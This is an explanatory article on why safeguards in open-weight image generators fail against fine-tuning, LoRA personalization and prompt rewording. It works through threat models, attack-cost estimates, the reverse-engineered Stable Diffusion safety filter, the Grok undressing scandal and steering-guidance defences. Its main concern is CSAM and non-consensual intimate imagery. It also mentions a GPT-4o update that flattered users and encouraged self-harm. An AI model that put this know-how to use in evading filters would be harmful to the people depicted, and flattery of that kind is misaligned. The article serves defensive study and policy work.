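# Why open-weight image generators are hard to make safe against fine-tuning and prompt attacks

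## What an open-weight image generator is

An open-weight image generator is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, called prompts, and whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns during training; together with a fairly short piece of code, they determine what it produces. Most open-weight image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in a series of steps, guided by the prompt. Stability AI, a London company, released the first widely used one, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022.

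An image generator is "open-weight" if people can download its weights, whatever the licence allows them to do with it. Some developers forbid commercial use or certain subjects, and others set almost no conditions, but in either case the person who downloads the file has the whole model. Customers use a hosted model, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 of April 2022, over the internet without getting a copy. Most of the difficulty in safeguarding open-weight models comes from this difference.

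### From a prompt to an image

A text-to-image model has three parts, which *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) describes for Stable Diffusion 1.x. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. An autoencoder converts images to and from a compressed form. A denoising network sits between these two and generates the image.

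The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x splits a prompt into at most 77 word-pieces and converts each into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Phrases with related meanings get similar embeddings, so a model can respond sensibly to wording that never occurred in its training captions. For the same reason, a list of banned words covers little of what a user might type.

The autoencoder reduces the computation needed to generate an image. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. The encoder half of the autoencoder compresses it to a smaller grid, called the latent, of 64 by 64 positions with four values at each. That is 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The generator works entirely on latents, and the decoder half expands the finished one into a picture. Without this compression, image generation on an ordinary home computer would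 be far slower.

The denoising network learns by estimating the noise added to images, over an enormous number of repetitions. Each time, the developers compress a captioned image to a latent x₀ and mix in random noise ε of a known strength. The network receives the mixture, xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε, along with the caption's embedding and the step number t, which fixes how much of the mixture is noise, and estimates ε. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To separate the noise from the image, the network has to learn what images with such captions tend to look like, so it comes to store associations between words and appearances.

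To generate an image, the program uses the same network but starts with a latent of pure noise, each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution. The network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of that estimate. This step is repeated a few dozen times, each time on the slightly cleaner latent. Early steps determine the layout and later ones the detail. Creţu and colleagues write this process as x = M(p, z), where the model M maps a prompt p and a starting noise z to an image x. Someone who sends prompts to a hosted service usually chooses only p, while someone who holds the weights can also choose z and alter M. Generating one image takes seconds on a graphics processor and minutes on an ordinary processor.

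No step in this process checks what the picture shows. A chatbot can refuse a request, but a diffusion model always returns some image, so a safeguard has to either run as a separate check outside the loop or change the associations inside the weights. A model can also often combine two things it learned from separate images into a picture unlike any it trained on, so it may be able to produce a forbidden image even if that image was absent from its training data.

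The three blocks also often come from different sources. Training all of them is expensive, and according to Creţu and colleagues, developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and use a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder, which stay fixed. A developer who carefully curates training images may therefore still release a text encoder that learned its associations from someone else's data.

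### Guidance

Left to itself, a denoising network follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is to run it twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and to exaggerate the difference:

guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

The unconditional prediction is the noise estimate without the prompt, the conditional prediction is the estimate with it, and w is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one entry of the latent the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.6. With w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 3.2. A scale of 0 would give 0.2 and ignore the prompt, and a scale of 1 would give the conditional value of 0.6. The program deliberately overshoots the conditional value, here to more than five times its size, so that pictures match their prompts more closely.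 This also makes the pictures somewhat less varied and, at high settings, their colours less natural.

Further training could disable a word by lowering its conditional prediction to 0.2, the same as the unconditional one. The difference would then be zero, and no value of w in the formula could amplify it. Some methods of concept erasure, the editing of a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, aim for roughly this. But a different phrase with a similar meaning has its own embedding and its own conditional prediction, which may still be far from the unconditional one.

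Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent grid and enlarges it again through layers of local filters. Newer generators such as FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, replace the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and lets each patch use information from every other patch and every word of the prompt. They also learn by flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction along a straight path between noise and image instead of estimating the noise itself. Both designs are usually called diffusion models, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune either one.

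### Fine-tuning, personalization and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new images. As in the original training, noise is added to the images, the model estimates that noise, and its weights are adjusted to improve the estimate. Illustrators use fine-tuning to get a consistent style, and shops use it to show their own products. It takes far less computation than the original training because the model can already depict light, anatomy and perspective. The procedure is the same whatever the images show, so it can teach a model a watercolour style or content that its developer deliberately excluded.

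Personalization is fine-tuning a model on one subject, such as a pet or a person, so that it can place that subject in new scenes. It takes three to ten pictures, according to Creţu and colleagues. The technique spread very soon after Stable Diffusion did. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how developers' choices shape the misuse of image and video generators, dates the best-known method to September 2022, one month after Stable Diffusion's release. Early sexual deepfakes from these models mostly showed celebrities, who already appeared in the models' training data. Personalization made anyone with a few photographs online a possible victim.

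What made all this cheap is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on to them. Much of a network consists of large matrices, that is, rectangular tables of weights. Take one with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Full fine-tuning may change all 1,000,000 entries. LoRA instead writes the change as a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

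Here W is the original matrix, B has 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 1,000 columns. A and B have 16,000 entries each, so training has to find 32,000 numbers instead of a million, or 3.2 per cent as many. Their product BA is a full 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and can change every entry of W. Training needs fewer numbers because the change can act along at most 16 independent directions. This limit is the "rank" in the method's name, and a face or a style seldom needs a higher one.

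LoRA saves more memory during training than the smaller file size alone would suggest, because training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts few weights. Creţu and colleagues report that fine-tuning or personalization with LoRA typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. The add-on is a separate file, far smaller than the model, that people can share on its own, switch on and off, or merge permanently into the model's weights.

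Changing a model usually requires a copy of its weights, but some companies sell fine-tuning of models they host. These companies can inspect the images that customers submit. Other web services will personalize a model at a click, and lack of skill no longer stops many people from changing one.

### What a release contains and what the developer gives up

An open-weight release usually includes the weights, the code that runs them and a licence, and sometimes a filter. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with all four and a user agreement, but users could switch the filter off. The filter and the licence are meant to restrain misuse, and both depend on the user's cooperation.

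DALL-E 2 shows what a developer can do when it keeps the weights. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI required registration with a verified email address, checked prompts and finished images, suspended users for suspicious activity and continuously updated the system. Researchers still got some sexual content past these controls. But Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people at scale, whereas derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.x became effective tools for doing so. The comparison only suggests that hosting helped, because the systems differed in other ways too. For example, OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data.

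When an open-weight model runs on a private computer, it sends no record of prompts or images to anyone, and the developer has no account to suspend. A developer that discovers a weakness can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people install it, and those who benefit from the weakness are the least likely to do so. It also can't recall the old version, which keeps working as before even if the developer abandons it. Black Forest Labs acknowledges in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), an account of its own safeguards, that nobody can fully withdraw all copies of a released model.

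People disagree about how much a licence can make up for this. Black Forest Labs describes the licences on its most capable open models as enforceable. They prohibit unlawful use and require whoever runs the model to apply filters. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for an open-weight model effectively unenforceable. Terms can be enforced against a business that offers image generation to the public, because it can be identified and has reason to fear a lawsuit, but they are effectively unenforceable against an anonymous person at home. Black Forest Labs says that it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. The company also released its two smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what the models are used for.

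### The leading models

The FLUX.2 family is fairly representative of the image generators people can now download. Black Forest Labs lists five models: FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, and four smaller [klein] models, with 4 to 9 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model's weights take up about 64 gigabytes, too much for a home graphics card without further compression, while a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8. The company expects the small models to be the most widely used on people's own machines.

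In February 2026 Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, claimed that FLUX led open-weight image models in capability. It also claimed that its founders had contributed three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading them, with over 400 million downloads in total. Its main open-weight rivals were Chinese, and it compared its models with ones from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, including Hunyuan Image 3.0. The ranking changes quickly, but it matters less for safety than one might expect because older models remain available after new ones are released.

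### The harms and their scale

Two kinds of images drive the concern about these models. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as United States law defines it, is any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. AI-made CSAM can harm real children directly by showing a recognisable child or reworking pictures of past abuse. It can also hinder investigators, who must work out whether a child in a photograph is real and needs help.

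The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, publishes the more tightly defined of the two main counts. The IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including some of children under two. It found 6,310, up from a little over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian. The count covers only still images that the IWF assessed as meeting the legal definition of CSAM. Most showed girls, and most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a larger figure for 2025, 8,029, but it includes videos and so is not comparable with the half-year count.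 All of these figures count only material that analysts found, so they are minimums, and they rise when analysts search harder as well as when offenders produce more.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) reports much larger numbers, which need more careful interpretation. It runs the CyberTipline, where US online companies must report suspected child exploitation they become aware of, and counts the reports that mention generative AI. It counted 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, and its *2025 CyberTipline Report* gave 1.5 million for 2025. More than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had been scanning data intended for training its models. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, written from Stanford in January 2026, traces confusion about these figures to one "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form, which companies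 tick for very different reasons. Amazon had stated that none of its reports concerned AI-made material. It had also set its scanner to err on the side of reporting, so many of the matches were false.

By August 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gave the 2025 total as "more than 400,000" and no longer mentioned Amazon's 1.1 million. The page divides the reports as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
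|---|---|
| A link to generative AI, but too little information to know how anyone used it | over 200,000 |
| Users who engaged with or altered an existing CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Users who tried to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
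| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

About half of the total is therefore of unknown character, and the category closest to what most readers would imagine is one of the smallest. NCMEC's count of files is a better guide to the volume of material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labelled only about 11,000 that way. The number of reports did rise from 4,700 to over 400,000, and the press still uses this rise to measure the problem, for instance in IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). But the researchers behind that article's figures warned that changes in detection and reporting may account for part of the rise.

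The evidence on NCII of adults is even more limited. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research firm Graphika that found 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had over 24 million unique visitors to their websites in September 2023. The number of visitors is a poor measure of the number of images or victims, and the figure is three years old. The vast majority of the people depicted are women and girls.

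None of these totals is broken down by generator, so the share produced by open-weight models is unknown. NCMEC's figures probably undercount images made with open-weight models. Companies file nearly all CyberTipline reports, and a company can report an attempted prompt only if it passes through its own service. An image made on a private computer comes to light only when someone uploads it, and perhaps not even then. The case against open-weight models in particular therefore rests on other evidence. From published research and material shared online, Kamachee and colleagues conclude that a small number of models did the most to enable the rise of AI-made NCII and CSAM after 2022, and that all of them had openly released weights, weak safeguards and training data that included pornography.

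## The threat model: what the attacker can do and what counts as safe

How well a safeguard works depends on who is trying to get past it, so security researchers start from a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they have and what counts as success for them. Two papers may both call a safeguard "robust" when one assumes an attacker who can only type prompts and the other assumes an attacker who has the whole model on their own machine.

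### What an attacker can reach

An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer of a hosted service, can only send prompts and see the images that come back. They can paraphrase a forbidden request, hint at its subject or build it from harmless words, and they can learn from the results.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can use them in two ways. A safeguard may withstand one and fail against the other. First, the attacker can study the model without changing it. They can choose the starting noise and calculate how a small change in the prompt would alter the network's noise estimate. A program can then search for wording that works on this particular model. Second, the attacker can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it.

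*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) tests a concept-erasure method mainly against attackers who use prompts. It calls attackers static if they know nothing about the model and prepare their prompts in advance, and adaptive if they know its weights and the erasure procedure and tune their prompts against the model. Mansi and colleagues think a defender should plan for adaptive attackers even when the weights are secret, since an insider could leak them or an outsider could reconstruct them. Neither kind of attacker changes the weights, and the paper examines weight changes separately, so a good score against an adaptive attacker is no evidence that a safeguard will survive fine-tuning.

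The attack success rate measures robustness. Here it is the share of test prompts for which an automatic detector finds the erased concept in the image. The rate depends heavily on the prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 with nothing erased scored from 17.9 to 98.9 per cent for nudity across five prompt sets. Adaptive prompts are not always the most successful. Against several of the erasure methods in the comparison, the most successful set was a static one that its makers had prepared on a similar model whose weights they had. An open-weight model can therefore also help people attack a related hosted model.

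Fine-tuning is the more serious threat. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

A safeguard for open weights has to survive ordinary use as well as attack, because people can undo it without meaning to. An illustrator who fine-tunes a model on watercolours, for example, may weaken a safeguard and never notice, because they never ask for the forbidden subject. If they publish the new version, everyone who downloads it gets the weakened safeguard too, probably without a warning. Casper and colleagues list both harmless and malicious fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour, though much of the research they cite concerns language models.

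### The security game

Creţu and colleagues model these kinds of access as a game, following cryptographers, who often define security by the probability that an attacker wins a precisely specified game. The attacker first chooses up to three things: an adaptation T, a way of changing the model; a prompt distribution P, a set of prompts with a probability for each; and a noise distribution Z, from which the starting noise will come. A function L assigns labels to finished images, and the attacker wants a particular label.

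1. The attacker applies T to the model M and gets an adapted model, M′ = T(M).
2. The attacker draws a prompt p from P and a starting noise z from Z.
3. The adapted model generates an image, x = M′(p, z).
4. The attacker wins if L(x) is the label they wanted.

T may leave the model unchanged, so the game also covers prompt attacks. The attacker's choices depend on their access.

| Access | Adaptation T | Prompts P | Starting noise Z |
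|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | none | free choice | the service's default |
| Hosted model with a fine-tuning service | a method the provider offers, on the customer's own data | free choice | the service's default |
| Downloaded model, left unchanged | none | free choice, with the weights as a guide | free choice |
| Downloaded model, changed | free choice | free choice, with the weights as a guide | free choice |

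The label can combine several properties. An attacker may want any picture of a certain cartoon character, or only a photorealistic one in a certain pose, and a model can be safe against the narrower goal but vulnerable to the broader one. For intimate images of a real person, the label would have to include that person's likeness, so the attacker usually must adapt the model first.

It is hard to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Creţu and colleagues had people judge most of their images, and the judges didn't always agree even about a harmless subject. For CSAM, Creţu and colleagues doubt that anyone could settle every case, and they suggest that developers instead aim for a model whose output offenders wouldn't find useful. But that requires knowing what offenders do find useful, and the research on this is old and predates AI-made images. Researchers also can't lawfully generate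 CSAM to test a defence, so they have to use innocent stand-ins, and a model's ability to produce the stand-in may differ from its ability to produce the real material.

### Why nobody can certify a model as safe

Ideally, a model would count as secure if the attacker could not win with any choice of T, P and Z. Creţu and colleagues explain that nobody can prove this about a text-to-image model because the theory of what such models can produce is too immature.

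Testing can't establish that a model is safe either, although it can show that one is unsafe by finding an attack that works. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x has a vocabulary of about 49,000 word-pieces, and a prompt can hold 75 of them, not counting its start and end markers. That allows more than 10³⁵⁰ different prompts, and each prompt gives a different picture for every starting noise. Adaptations are even harder to cover, since every possible set of training images defines another one. A tester who finds no working attack has learned only that the ones they tried don't work.

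### Measuring difficulty instead

Attackers can't try everything either, so Creţu and colleagues ask how long a given attacker would need. Their condition for security is

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, t₂ is the time it takes to generate and check one image, and Q is the number of images the attacker needs for a good chance of success. The developer chooses t_max, the time for which the model should hold out. Creţu and colleagues mention 20 years as an example.

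Q depends on r, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. In the experiments, Q is the smallest n for which this chance is at least 0.95.

Suppose a developer has erased a cartoon character from a model, and an attacker tries to recover it using prompts alone, at five seconds an image. The weights don't change, so t₁ is zero. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, Q is 299 and the search takes 25 minutes. If the safeguard blocks 99.9 per cent of attempts, so that only 0.1 per cent succeed, Q is 2,995 and the search still takes only a little over four hours. For small r, Q is roughly 3 divided by r.

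At the same speed, an attacker could make about 126 million attempts in 20 years. For the model to resist attack for that long, the success rate would have to be about one in 42 million per attempt. Even then, an attacker who rented a hundred graphics cards could make as many attempts in 73 days. The developer would also struggle to confirm so low a rate. By the same calculation, they would have to generate about 126 million images without a single success to be 95 per cent confident of it. This test would take as much computing as the attack and would cover only one choice of prompts and noise.

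Fine-tuning makes most of this effort pointless. On one professional graphics card, Creţu and colleagues needed 16 minutes to fine-tune a model and 36 to personalize one. Fine-tuning can also greatly raise r. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character created after the model's release, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses, as requested. At that rate two attempts are enough. With 16 minutes of fine-tuning, the whole attack takes 16 minutes and ten seconds, whether the original success rate was one in a hundred or one in a million. The attacker will choose whichever is quicker, prompting the original model or fine-tuning it first, so pushing r further below about 1.5 per cent doesn't slow this attacker. This calculation leaves out the time needed to collect training pictures, which is short for a popular cartoon character.

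Creţu and colleagues therefore say that a developer of a closed model should aim to make Q very large, while a developer of an open-weight model should aim to bring t₁ close to t_max, so that a successful adaptation takes about as much effort as training from scratch. In their tests of models trained on filtered data, the attacker never needed more than 12 prompts, even without adapting the model.

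Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, as they acknowledge. People who make CSAM are already breaking the law, may share costs, and may be willing to wait days if they think that is less risky than obtaining photographs of real abuse. A small Q is therefore good evidence that a defence fails, while a large Q is weaker evidence that it works.

The formula also counts only the time to the first success. Suppose again that r is 1 per cent, either because one prompt in a hundred works every time or because every prompt works one time in a hundred. In the first case, an attacker who finds a working prompt can reuse it to produce as many images as they like. In the second, each further image takes another hundred attempts on average. Both models have the same r, although the first is far more useful to someone who wants images in bulk.

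### The same success rate on a server and at home

In the earlier example of the erased cartoon character, the attack had a success rate of 0.1 per cent. If the model runs behind a service that suspends an account after 20 suspicious prompts, each account has about a 2 per cent chance of success before it is suspended. The attacker can open more than one account, as Creţu and colleagues point out, but 2,995 attempts would take 150 accounts, each perhaps with its own email address or payment card. Opening that many is slow, costs money and leaves traces. If a prompt works, the service can then block it for every customer.

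On a home computer, the same 2,995 attempts take four hours, and nobody counts them. The attacker can also share what they find. A model usually gives the same image for the same prompt and starting noise, so once one person has found a pair that works, anyone with the same model file can use it on the first attempt. The developer can't block that pair in copies people already have.

This comparison assumes that the service can recognise suspicious prompts. If it can't, customers can search for a prompt that works much as they would on their own computers, apart from the service's price and speed. A low success rate protects a hosted model mainly because attackers must make many failed attempts, which the operator may notice.

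### The argument about open weights

The case that open-weight models are unusually hard to safeguard has four premises, and Casper and colleagues support all of them:

1. A safeguard outside the weights works only if whoever operates the model runs it.
2. Whoever holds the weights can alter a safeguard inside them.
3. The holder can make unlimited attempts, and nobody sees them.
4. The developer can't recall the copies.

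Given these premises, a safeguard in an open-weight model holds against a determined attacker only if undoing it takes about as much work as building the ability from scratch. Under the first premise, the attacker can leave out any filter, so only what is in the weights can stop them. Under the second, they can change the weights too, so what matters is how much work that takes. Under the third, no ban or limit cuts the work short. Under the fourth, the safeguard has to withstand methods invented years after the release, because attackers can still try them on the old file. The amount of work is therefore the only deterrent left. Making the safeguard harder to undo than training a new model adds no useful protection, since anyone willing to do that much work could train one instead. The further the work falls below that level, the more the released model has saved the attacker.

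Fine-tuning currently takes far less computing time than training a model from scratch. Creţu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.x took tens of thousands of GPU hours to train. Even 10,000 hours would be 37,500 times as long as their 16-minute fine-tuning run, though the hardware was different.

Some of these premises are more certain than others. The first is almost indisputable for someone who runs a model privately. Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of research problems specific to open weights because users can disable them so easily. They illustrate the fourth premise with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model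 that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues concede that a developer can still make an open model harder to find by withdrawing support for it.

The third premise is true of generating images on a private computer, but not of publishing altered models or sharing finished images, which people do on websites whose operators can see what is uploaded. The second premise is only that the holder *can* alter a safeguard, and how easily they can do it is an empirical question. Developers who train models to resist fine-tuning are trying to raise t₁, and it doesn't follow from the argument that they must fail.

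Few attackers would train a model from scratch, because they can download an older one with weaker safeguards. If that model already produces what they want, "building the ability anew" should mean the effort of using it, which may be close to zero. Even a perfect safeguard on a new release would deny them only what the new model does better, such as greater realism or closer likenesses. This is a reason to care most about safeguards on models that are well ahead of what people can already download.

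The conclusion also doesn't cover attackers who aren't determined. Many people will give up on something that takes an evening, even if a patient attacker would barely notice the delay. A safeguard can therefore fail the test in the argument and still prevent some misuse. How much it prevents has to be measured separately.

### A closed model that customers can fine-tune

Paid fine-tuning of a hosted model falls between "open" and "closed" access, since customers gain some control over the weights without getting the file. Creţu and colleagues mention OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o, although it trained the model to interpret images, not generate them. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the studies that broke models' safeguards by tampering used such services. Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't guarantee that a safeguard inside them will stay intact.

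Still, only the second of the four premises applies to such a service, and only in part, because the provider decides which methods to offer. The provider can also inspect the training images, filter the altered model's output, record attempts, and delete the altered model if a customer misuses it. But a company that fine-tunes on any images a customer uploads, and checks nothing afterwards, gives that customer much the same t₁ as an open-weight release would.

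### Grok

The mass misuse of Grok counts against the assumption that closed weights mean safety. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which runs it inside his social network, X. In late December 2025, Grok gained a button that let users edit any image on X. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, citing the news agency AFP, dates this to just before Christmas, while The Independent dates it to 29 December. People soon used the button to undress real women and children in photographs.

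The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. The group took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period and classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same article gives a narrower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

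According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH used an AI tool to identify sexualized images and didn't take the prompts into account. Its total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with images generated from text alone, so we can't tell from it how many victims there were. The estimate includes about 23,000 sexualized images of children. Even a much lower figure would be appalling, but this one is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. That turns an estimate into a minimum, and "sexualized" is a looser category than the legal definition of CSAM.

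Users didn't need Grok's weights to do any of this. In the terms of the security game, they left the model unchanged and accepted the default noise, and "a few words and a picture" were enough, as Vergnolle puts it. The first premise explains why closed weights didn't help. A safeguard outside the weights works only if the operator runs it, and xAI, Grok's operator, had launched the feature without an effective one. DALL-E 2 was also closed, but OpenAI had put controls around it from the start.

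Because the weights were closed, xAI could change the system for everyone at once. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image editing to paying users, which Engadget dismissed as merely turning the problem into a premium feature. On 14 January the company announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported this the next morning. According to the German broadcaster DW, which quotes the same announcement, X would also block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

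CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualized images of people despite the restrictions, even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. By October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had added limits to the separate Grok service, including one that stops users in Britain from generating pornography.

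Regulators also had a company to question. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and used its legal powers to find out how X had assessed the risk of illegal content and handled users' reports. The investigation has been slow. In October 2026 Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but hadn't issued even a provisional view on whether X had complied with its duties. The European Commission is conducting its own investigation. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that undress people without their consent, and Antena 3 reports that the Commission has told Google, Apple and Meta to check their platforms for banned apps. The ban covers using such a system as well as selling one, but regulators will find it much harder to detect use on a private computer than an app in an app store.

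Grok also shows a gap in the security game, which measures how long one attacker would need. On X, the harm came from a great many people who made almost no effort. A delay of 25 minutes per image would probably have deterred most of them, though it is trivial for the determined attacker in the cartoon example. Estimating total harm also requires knowing how many people would try at each level of difficulty, which the formula doesn't include.

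## Filters that run alongside the model

Most image services rely on inference-time safeguards, which run alongside the trained model whenever someone requests an image and don't change its weights. If the first premise is right, these safeguards work only where the person operating the model chooses to run them.

A prompt filter checks the request before the model starts. It may be a list of banned words or a trained text classifier, and in an editing tool it can also check the uploaded photograph. It saves computation by stopping a bad request before generation, but it can easily miss a forbidden picture described in innocent words. An image classifier checks the finished picture before the user gets it. Its result doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but the computation has already been spent on any image it blocks. Steering guidance alters the noise estimate at every generation step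 to move the picture away from a named concept, and the user still gets an image because nothing is blocked. Like the other two filters, it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

None of these filters can establish consent, because a nude picture that its subject agreed to may be identical to one she knows nothing about. A service that wants to prevent NCII therefore has to block something broader, such as undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph, even though this means refusing some lawful requests.

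### The filter that came with Stable Diffusion

The filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 was a simple image classifier. Its developers published the code without explaining it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it classified images.

The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and text into embeddings, in such a way that a picture and a fitting description get similar ones. It went through four steps:

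1. CLIP converted the finished picture into an embedding, e.
2. The program compared e with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇. The developers had made each of these in advance from a word or phrase for something they wanted to block.
3. The measure of comparison was cosine similarity, cos(e, c) = e·c / (|e||c|). It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
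4. Each concept had its own threshold, τᵢ. If cos(e, cᵢ) was greater than τᵢ for even one concept, the user got a black square.

Three further embeddings stood for depictions of children. When a picture was close to one of them, the program lowered all 17 thresholds for that picture rather than blocking it outright. For example, with invented numbers, a picture with a similarity of 0.19 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20 would pass. If it also resembled a picture of a child, the threshold might fall to 0.18, and the program would block it.

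All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. The filter did not block violence or gore, even when the victim was a child, because images of children only triggered a stricter test for sexual content. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL-E at the time. Rando and colleagues found that modest rewording of prompts got some sexual content past the filter too.

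The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. When they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman, it blocked none. CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts, an unintended effect that nobody would have guessed from the code.

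The developers released only the embeddings of the filter's concepts, so no one could read the list itself. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy did more harm than good. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly, while a company building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion had no way of knowing that the filter ignored violence. The filter was also added late, nine days after Stability AI first gave the model to researchers and only three days before the public release. Anyone who ran the model themselves could switch the filter off.

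Black Forest Labs now supplies filters with its open-weight models to help deployers detect forbidden use. Its own hosted service filters for hate, violence, gore and self-harm as well as sexual content. But in June 2026, the 2022 filter was still the usual choice among the few people who put any image check on their Hugging Face demonstrations.

### Steering each step away from a concept

Ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. Steering guidance adds a term that pushes the other way for an unwanted concept. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the formula for a well-known version, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which in the terms used earlier is

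guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional) − μ × (concept − unconditional)

The new quantity, "concept", is the network's noise estimate when its prompt is a list of unwanted things. The factor μ sets how strong the correction is and varies with the prompt and the concept. In the earlier example, the unconditional prediction was 0.2, the conditional one was 0.6 and w was 7.5, which gave 3.2. Suppose the concept prediction is 0.5 and μ is 4. The program subtracts 4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.2 and continues with 2.0. It repeats the correction at later steps, which gradually moves the picture away from the concept.

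A second method, SAFREE, acts earlier, by correcting the prompt's embedding. If part of the prompt lies close to a set of unsafe phrases, it moves that part away from them before the network uses it. Both methods require someone to list the unsafe phrases. Shin and colleagues used 17 for nudity and four for violence.

Steering guidance needs no training and can be added to any diffusion model, so it seems a natural second layer for a model from which the developer has already erased a concept. Shin and colleagues tested this combination on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They unlearned nudity or violence at four different strengths with a method called DUO, then added SLD or SAFREE. They used 95 prompts designed to draw out nudity and 150 chosen for violence, and classified the resulting images automatically. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a safe image.

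| Strength of unlearning | Nudity: unlearning only | with SLD | with SAFREE | Violence: unlearning only | with SLD | with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90 | 95 | 94 | 61 | 56 | 54 |
| Strong | 93 | 94 | 84 | 75 | 77 | 79 |
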